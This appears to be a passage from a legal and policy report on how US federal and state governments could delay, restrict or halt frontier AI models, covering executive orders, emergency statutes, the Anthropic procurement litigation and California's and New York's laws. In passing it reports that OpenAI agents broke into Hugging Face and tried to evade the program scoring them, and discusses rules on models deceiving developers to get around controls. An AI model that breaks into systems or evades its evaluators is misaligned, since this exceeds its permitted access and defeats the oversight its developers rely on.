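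On the same day, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Both companies were then serving government-approved customers, Anthropic under a legal order and OpenAI because it had agreed to.

OpenAI's own safety rules did not require such a narrow release. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was below the Critical threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way of using a model and gave this as one reason for a phased release, so it might have phased the release even without the government's request. The request seems to have made the first phase much smaller and given officials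 a say over who was in it.

CAISI kept testing the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad launch (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. He said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). If those changes included the model's safeguards, the government influenced the product as well as its release date.

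Axios called this the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American company to restrict a model's launch. The White House had reportedly also asked Anthropic to limit the rollout of its earlier model Mythos in the spring, but Anthropic had itself decided against a general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Ball and Frazier recount that Anthropic gave access to a select group of private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. It is hard to know how much the request changed, since Anthropic was already holding the model back, whereas OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 widely and waited.

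### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House objected to the phrase "green light". An official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." Citing the June executive order, the official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that they meet government experts and submit to tests voluntarily.

The official's account seems legally correct. As far as the public terms show, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without violating the executive order or its agreement with CAISI. But the account omits that the government tested the model, had a say over each early customer and indicated when it was satisfied, and that OpenAI did not launch widely until then. OpenAI said that officials supported its plan for a broader launch unless the additional testing raised concerns. This put OpenAI in much the same position as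 a company applying for a licence.

Several observers drew that conclusion. Axios wrote that Washington was starting to treat the most advanced models as products that need government review before wide release. The Decoder wrote that the episode showed "just how voluntary that review really is". In the subtitle of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray had already described the order as a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications".

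The comparison to licensing has limits. A licensing system normally covers everyone who wants to do the licensed activity, but Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6 with no publicly known request to hold them back. The administration may have considered those models less dangerous. One case, or two with Mythos, is also little evidence from which to describe a system.

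OpenAI had fewer procedural protections than a licence applicant usually would. A licensing statute would usually specify who decides, on what criteria and by when, and would let a rejected applicant appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, no deadline to hold the government to and no order to challenge in court. The company wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" and asked for a repeatable one, so it was objecting to the lack of rules as well as to losing access to customers.

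### Why companies comply

OpenAI explained its decision by calling the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This reasoning makes sense only if the company thought refusing might delay the general release even longer. It had a recent example in Fable 5, which was still offline. Fortune (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which described its situation as voluntary, with Anthropic, which had been left with no choice.

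The threat of an export order can work even without a strong legal case, because a developer would have to keep its product off the market, or risk prosecution, while a court considered the order. Accepting a two-week delay is a much smaller burden. Kessler made the connection fairly explicit in a July remark about BIS's tools.

The government is also a customer, and a developer on bad terms with the administration could lose business. Section 2 of the executive order requires CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and some of that business could be at risk. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which showed that officials were willing to use the government's buying power against an AI company. Officials are not known to have mentioned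 contracts to OpenAI in June, so it is unclear how much the possible loss of business mattered.

The administration's goodwill had a more immediate value because officials were still writing the framework that would apply to later models. OpenAI said it was working with them on that framework, and a public refusal was unlikely to help.

Ball and Frazier give a reason for developers to cooperate even without official pressure. They imagine a company that releases a model with strong hacking ability a few days before the November elections. If something then went wrong with local election systems, people would blame the model, whether or not it was responsible. The company would be easier to defend if it had let CAISI test the model first. They also expect developers to cooperate because a working voluntary system makes a compulsory one less likely.

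These reasons are strongest when a company is close to a release and the government asks for a short delay. A request to stop research burdens the company differently, and the response to one in December 2026 was less clear. According to a summary on Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

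In their joint statement of 5 December on recent advances in cryptography, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They may have been politely refusing the request, or they may have agreed to more in private. The request reportedly concerned what the companies do with models internally, which the GPT-5.6 request did not cover. Federal law allows secrecy orders for some inventions, but the government is not publicly known to have issued one here.

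The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, writing the same month, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few companies. Her objection applies to any such request, since a developer elsewhere could continue the same work even if both companies complied fully.

### The unpublished framework and the White House Accord

The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The government did not publish a framework by that date and is not known to have published one since. Because the benchmark is classified, the public cannot tell whether it exists. The executive order did not require the agencies to publish the framework, so they may have shown one to developers privately. Outsiders cannot find out what a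 developer should submit, how long the government's review should take, or what result would lead officials to ask for a delay.

The administration's next public step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on how companies should supervise themselves. Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, during OpenAI's training pause. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

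*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watching for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from each of these groups and make sure the company deals with their findings.

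The accord covers training more directly than the CAISI agreements do, at least on paper. But none of its reported terms provides for halting a model, and the government has no part in any of the four layers. An auditor who found a company's controls failing during a training run could report this to the board committee but could not stop the run. The board could stop it, but it already had that power without the accord.

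Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

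The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress enacted the four layers as they stand, frontier developers would have a legal duty to monitor and audit their models, but the government would still need a separate power to block a model's training or release.

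## Emergency and national-security statutes in the United States

If a developer refused a request to stop, the president's lawyers would look for an existing statute. Congress has passed several to deal with wars, emergencies and secrets, most of them decades before anyone trained a language model. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal survey from when President Biden's AI order was in force, considers whether such laws could support a full licensing system for frontier models and gives the short answer "no". However, an order against one model requires less statutory authority than a licensing system, and some of these laws come closer to allowing it than others.

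### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. Before using it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. Declaring an emergency requires little beyond the president's signature. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and President Biden later relied on that declaration to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who might be training powerful models.

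During an emergency, the president may investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This power could cover some releases; LawAI suggests that the government might require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The power is much harder to apply to a domestic training run, because a company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas is not obviously dealing with any foreigner. The government would argue that "interest" is a broad word and that frontier developers have foreign investors and customers. But a shareholder does not ordinarily own a company's property, and a future customer has no interest in a model that does not yet exist.

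IEEPA also bars the president from restricting, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as publications and films. In 2020 federal courts blocked the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exemption. LawAI considers it unsettled whether the exemption covers weights sent overseas. A model's answers look more like information than its weights do, so the exemption probably protects an online service better than a transfer of weights. The government could reply that a model capable of breaking into a computer network is a tool, whatever form its output takes. The exemption also excludes some materials already under export control.

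In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation, but the majority held that this did not include a power to tax. The ruling makes creative readings of the Act riskier, but it would weaken a stop order less than one might expect, because the Act also uses the verb "prohibit" and the Court left the president's power to block foreign transactions in place.

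### The Defense Production Act

To issue an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), the president, or an agency acting for him, must judge that it will promote the "national defense", a term whose definition Congress has repeatedly widened. The Act does not require a foreign threat or a declared emergency. According to official guidance, its powers can help the country deal with cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics.

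Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two main powers. The government can make a company accept a contract and perform it before its other work. BIS, the export-control agency, runs the rating system, in which "DX" contracts come first, then "DO" contracts, then unrated ones. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary, but no president has used this allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

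The federal government has used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to increase supplies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used priority orders to obtain masks and ventilators sooner. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how courts might treat AI regulation, argues that judges would limit the DPA to this purpose and reject its use as a safety law. It adds that model weights are hardly a scarce material, since anyone who has them can copy them. This is a good argument against using the DPA to block a release.

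The argument is weaker for training, because advanced chips and computing time are scarce. LawAI describes two ways the government could use the Defense Production Act to slow or stop training: allocating chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or ordering a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. LawAI calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely. Still, the government has a reasonable textual argument, since allocating a data centre to one user always means denying it to another.

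The DPA also lets the government demand information. Biden used section 705 to require developers to report on their largest models and safety tests, and the Commerce Department began collecting reports by late January 2024. Critics said the Act was about production, not restriction. LawAI found their objections legally dubious, whereas Mark and Scher consider the risk of litigation too high for a regulator to depend on the Act. No court settled the matter, because nobody sued before President Trump revoked Biden's order. Officials cannot stop a run by demanding information, though they could learn that one was under way. Section 708 might be more useful if several developers wanted to pause together, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the president has approved.

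Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, but Section 708 is one of a few provisions that do not expire. The 2019 renewal of the temporary provisions ran only to September 2025, so an order under them in December 2026 would be valid only if a later extension covered that date. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which suggests that the Pentagon believed it was in force then, but this is not reliable evidence that it would be in force in December.

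### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) gives the president power over communications equipment. Under subsection (c), a president who has proclaimed a war, a threat of war or another national emergency may shut down or take control of radio stations, as well as any device that emits electromagnetic radiation over a wide range of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles.

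LawAI thinks "device" could arguably include most of the computers used to build and run AI, but doubts that a court would agree. That doubt seems justified, because Congress was worried about enemy aircraft navigating by American radio signals, and aircraft can't navigate by a rack of processors.

Subsection (d) is more promising because it covers facilities for wire communication, which plausibly include a data centre's internet connections. The president must first proclaim that a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States exists. If a foreign state were using a model to attack American networks, the government could argue that such a threat existed. Even then, closing the connections would cut the model off from its users, but the data centre's chips could continue a training run without them.

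### Secrecy orders and restricted data

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The Act does not require an emergency. An order normally lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. In 1978 the office issued orders on two cryptographic inventions at the NSA's request, then lifted them within months after the inventors protested publicly.

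The Invention Secrecy Act depends on someone applying for a patent. A developer that keeps its weights and training methods as trade secrets gives the Patent Office nothing to act on, which may be one reason the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research in December instead of ordering them to. AI companies do file patent applications, and publishing a model might disclose an invention under a secrecy order. In an unusual case, the order could delay an open release of weights, but it would not prevent the company from training the model or using it privately.

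The Atomic Energy Act goes further because it applies without a patent application. It restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, including data that a private person worked out from public sources. If the Energy Department believes that someone is about to break these rules, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. LawAI suggests that the department could declare certain models likely to produce restricted data and require a permit for them. The government would have to show why it expected a particular model to reveal such data, and often that the developer had reason to believe someone would use it to harm the United States or help a foreign country.

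*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is the best precedent for the government. A magazine planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, and a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication under the Atomic Energy Act. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. By analogy, a judge might forbid the release of a model that could explain bomb design to any user. Stopping its training would be harder, because no information has been disclosed while the unfinished model remains inside the company. The Act also does not cover models whose danger lies in hacking or biology.

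### Technology from foreign adversaries

A 2019 executive order based on IEEPA lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit transactions in information and communications technology that a foreign adversary's companies designed, made or supplied, if the secretary finds an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States. The adversaries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2024 Commerce used the power to ban sales in the United States of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

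Commerce could probably use this power to bar a Chinese developer from selling access to a model in the United States. Blocking an open-weight model would be harder, because a ban on new transactions does not delete copies that Americans have already downloaded, and the developer could invoke IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The power is close to useless against a model that an American company trained from scratch. The government might argue that Chinese citizens on the staff had helped to design it, but the supplier would still be American. The government would have a better case against an American product built on a Chinese model.

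### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government can also refuse to buy from a developer and tell its contractors to do the same. Its dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested how far this power extends. The company's contracts barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

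The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government responded to Anthropic's refusal. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access within days. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two procurement statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41.

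The formal designations were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Section 3252 covers purchases for sensitive national-security systems. The Justice Department told the court that a designation under this section did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). A contractor could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately objected. Neither designation prevented Anthropic from training models or selling them to the public. The company announced its Mythos model on 7 April, five weeks later, and the NSA reportedly began using it that month.

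Hegseth's announcement could have disrupted Anthropic's AI training if companies had obeyed it literally. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and also sells cloud services to the military, so it would have had to choose between the two customers. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the announcement. LawAI had suggested using federal contracts to forbid contractors to deal with developers that ignored safety conditions. Unlike Hegseth's post on X, such a clause would have gone through the procurement rules. LawAI called the idea novel and aggressive but thought it would likely survive in court.

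Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, and the results conflict. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August and set aside the section 3252 designation. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a hearing. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote to its chief executive, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. Any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) records that the court had already received an appeal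 in April from an earlier stage of the case.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on section 4713 on 25 September. Two of the three judges held that "manipulate", in the statute's definition of supply-chain risk, did not require a bad motive. They looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

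The government's argument is somewhat persuasive when the product is a weapon or an intelligence system. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a less convincing reason to call the supplier a saboteur.

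Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request is publicly known, so the section 4713 designation still stands.

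### Weights, code and outputs as speech

Even if a statute covered a model, its developer could argue that a stop order violated its First Amendment right to free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so Mark and Scher rely on lower-court cases. They distinguish between a model's weights, its training code and the text it produces.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training code under the First Amendment. In the 1990s case *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a researcher challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and courts treated its human-readable source code as expression. Engineers read and discuss training algorithms in much the same way. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not cover model weights, because weights work as instructions to a machine and people do not use them to explain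 ideas to each other. LawAI also considers weights easier to restrict than other software.

Outputs are harder to classify. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a model, as they would protect text written with any other tool, and note that readers also have a right to receive speech. They do not expect courts to treat the model itself as a speaker. If they are right, an order against an online service would raise a stronger speech claim than an order against training, because it would take a writing tool away from millions of people.

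A government order that forbids speech before it happens is a prior restraint, which courts nearly always reject. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They expect a ban on publishing AI research to face this test and usually fail it, because *The Progressive* involved the hydrogen bomb, a weapon of proven power, and no one had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They wrote in September 2025, and the government could now cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though that was far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb would be.

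Courts are more tolerant of pre-approval than of outright bans. A licensing system for protected speech can be lawful if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. A rule that has nothing to do with the content of the speech may not need these safeguards. Mark and Scher therefore think that Congress could require approval before a model's release. A sudden order to one company, with no published criteria, would lack most of the safeguards, and in this respect it would be constitutionally weaker than a permanent licensing system, even though many people would consider licensing more intrusive.

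The government would reply that it was restricting what a model can do, not what anyone may say. Courts have often accepted that argument about software, including code for making untraceable guns. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training terrorist groups in peaceful uses of the law, without proof that an attack was imminent. The government's argument is strong for an order restricting the release of weights and probably stronger for one blocking a training run, because a company is not communicating with the public during training. It is much weaker if the order also forbids researchers to publish what they have learned.

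Anthropic won a retaliation claim in California that did not depend on whether model weights are speech. Any developer that had recently criticised the administration could make the same argument against a stop order. The argument remains in dispute because the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims in a separate case.

### The major questions doctrine

The Constitution also divides power between Congress and the president. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to use an old statute to decide something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. The Court held that the agency's statutory power to set a "best system of emission reduction" did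 not clearly authorise the plan. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system of AI approvals, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. None of the statutes above mentions AI models, and Congress has been considering bills to create a power specifically to halt them. A developer would cite those bills as evidence that the power did not already exist.

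The government has two decent answers to a major questions objection. First, ordering a developer to stop one training run is a much smaller use of power than restructuring the electricity industry, even if the run costs billions of dollars. Second, Congress makes emergency statutes broad on purpose because it cannot predict every emergency. The tariff ruling leaves room for the second answer, since only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The doctrine's place in emergency and foreign-affairs cases is therefore less secure than Mark and Scher's account of domestic regulation might suggest.

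### Stopping a domestic run in 48 hours

Suppose an American company is training a model in Texas with American staff, on computers it rents from a cloud provider. The president believes the finished model will be able to disable power grids and wants the run stopped within 48 hours, but the company refuses. An export-control letter would not apply to this run.

Title I of the DPA, if it is in force, is the least bad fit. It applies to domestic companies and needs no emergency declaration, and Mark and Scher note that priority orders already govern the Pentagon's cloud contracts. The Pentagon could place a DX-rated order with the cloud provider for all the capacity the developer is using. In an emergency, the regulations allow the government to require an answer within 12 hours, or within six if the harm has already begun. The provider would have to displace the developer's unrated work,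 and the Act would protect it from a claim for breaking its contract. Wilful refusal is a crime. The developer could look for computing capacity elsewhere, but few data centres have enough to spare for a frontier run at a day's notice.

If the developer owned the data centre and did not sell computing time, a priority order would fit less well. The president would probably have to use the allocation power, and would have no modern precedent for doing so.

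The developer would ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, and its best argument would be that the government did not want the computers. A priority order is supposed to obtain something for national defence, and the government would obtain nothing by leaving the chips idle. The order would look more ordinary if the Pentagon used the chips, for example to search for flaws in the software that runs power grids. Officials would also have to be careful about what they said in public, since Judge Lin used Trump's and Hegseth's posts as evidence against them. If officials said that the president was shutting down a dangerous AI, the statement would be accurate, but it would help the developer prove that the order was a pretext.

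The developer would also argue that Congress never clearly gave the president such a power, and that the developer had received no hearing. The government could answer the second objection better than it did in Anthropic's case, where Judge Lin found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing, because a credible threat to the power grid within days would be urgent. If the Defense Production Act had lapsed, the president would have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and find a foreign interest in the run. Without any statute, his action would resemble President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1952.

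A legally weak order might still last long enough to disrupt a training run. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case, weighing military needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A judge who took the same view could leave the computers with the Pentagon for weeks. If the judge blocked the order instead, the developer could resume from its last saved copy of the model and would have lost perhaps two days.

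## State laws in California and New York, and the bills for a federal power to halt

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has a law on frontier models, and so does New York, but neither law lets an official order a halt. Both legislatures had first passed stronger bills that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed the bill there in 2024. New York's governor signed her state's bill in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it.

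### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

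A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escapes control. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. With each release, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It does not need anyone's approval for either document.

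The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The state therefore receives regular information about internal use, which the federal testing agreements may miss. The public does not see these assessments because, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed them from the disclosure rules while the bill was going through the legislature.

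Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause injury, death or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in would probably count only under that exception. The agents tried to evade the program scoring them, as Perez recounts, but OpenAI could dispute that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

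Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, according to the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. The Office of Emergency Services can review reports and pass them to other authorities, but it cannot give a developer orders. A company that publishes its documents, follows its framework and describes the dangers honestly can release a very dangerous model without violating SB 53.

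SB 53 comes closest to requiring a halt where it penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. If OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical threshold is part of that framework, the company would violate the Act by continuing development without adequate safeguards. But a $1 million penalty is very little compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The company could also rewrite the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

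### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original text went much further. Section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model's own conduct. The attorney general could seek an injunction, as well as penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

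That version also covered some internal use, because "deploy" included using a model as well as offering it to others. It made exceptions for training, developing or evaluating the model. A company could therefore have trained a model that was too dangerous to release, but could not have used it in its own business. It is less clear whether the development exception would have let the company use the model to build its successor.

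Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An "unreasonable risk" is hard for a company to identify in advance, although courts apply similar standards in negligence cases. On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that replaced the entire original article with one modelled on SB 53. The new article drops the ban on release and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction. It also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

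New York's law is slightly stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for reporting on internal use. The office can also require further reports by regulation.

Section 1428 of the amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026), sets up a registration system that resembles licensing. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Since "develop" presumably includes training, this is a rare American rule that makes training conditional on a filing with the government. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact details, and the section gives the office no ground for refusing one because a model is dangerous. A company that files nothing faces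 a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The section applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

### Whether an attorney general could still get an injunction

Neither law now mentions an injunction against a model. SB 53 lets employees seek an injunction if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, so a developer would argue that California's legislature provided for injunctions where it wanted them. The argument is stronger in New York, where legislators wrote the remedy into the statute and then removed it.

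The attorneys general could reasonably reply that both laws, by their own terms, "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". California's Unfair Competition Law allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, which can include violating another statute. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law is similar but requires repeated or persistent illegality. No court is publicly known to have decided whether either of these older laws can support an injunction against a violation of the frontier statutes.

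Even if a state court can issue an injunction, it would be enforcing duties that are mostly about paperwork. The court might forbid a release until the developer published the required report, after which the developer could go ahead. An injunction would matter more if the developer were breaking a promise in its framework to stop training. The court might then order the developer to stop, but only because it had made the promise and had not yet withdrawn it.

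### The federal threat to both laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal a state statute, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) concludes that the California and New York laws generally cannot be pre-empted without an act of Congress. The Justice Department could still challenge the laws on other grounds, such as that they unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The order makes the laws more expensive for states to defend, but developers still have to obey them unless a court blocks them.

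Congress could override both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as targeting state laws related to AI development, which would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

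*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on Senate talks about a different bill. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would override state AI laws. In return, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have, and had published no text.

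Neither proposal is publicly known to have passed either house. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Two texts for an explicit power

Under SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began to train a model above certain thresholds of computing power and cost. A full shutdown meant stopping the training itself and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The bill did not let an agency order a shutdown, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to enforce the law, and the developer would have had the technical means to obey.

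Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he accepted that California needed safety rules but objected that the bill was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). He then convened a group of experts, whose report led to SB 53 and its emphasis on disclosure. His objection was reasonable in 2024, when nobody had publicly reported a frontier model breaking into another company's systems, but it would be harder to make after the summer of 2026.

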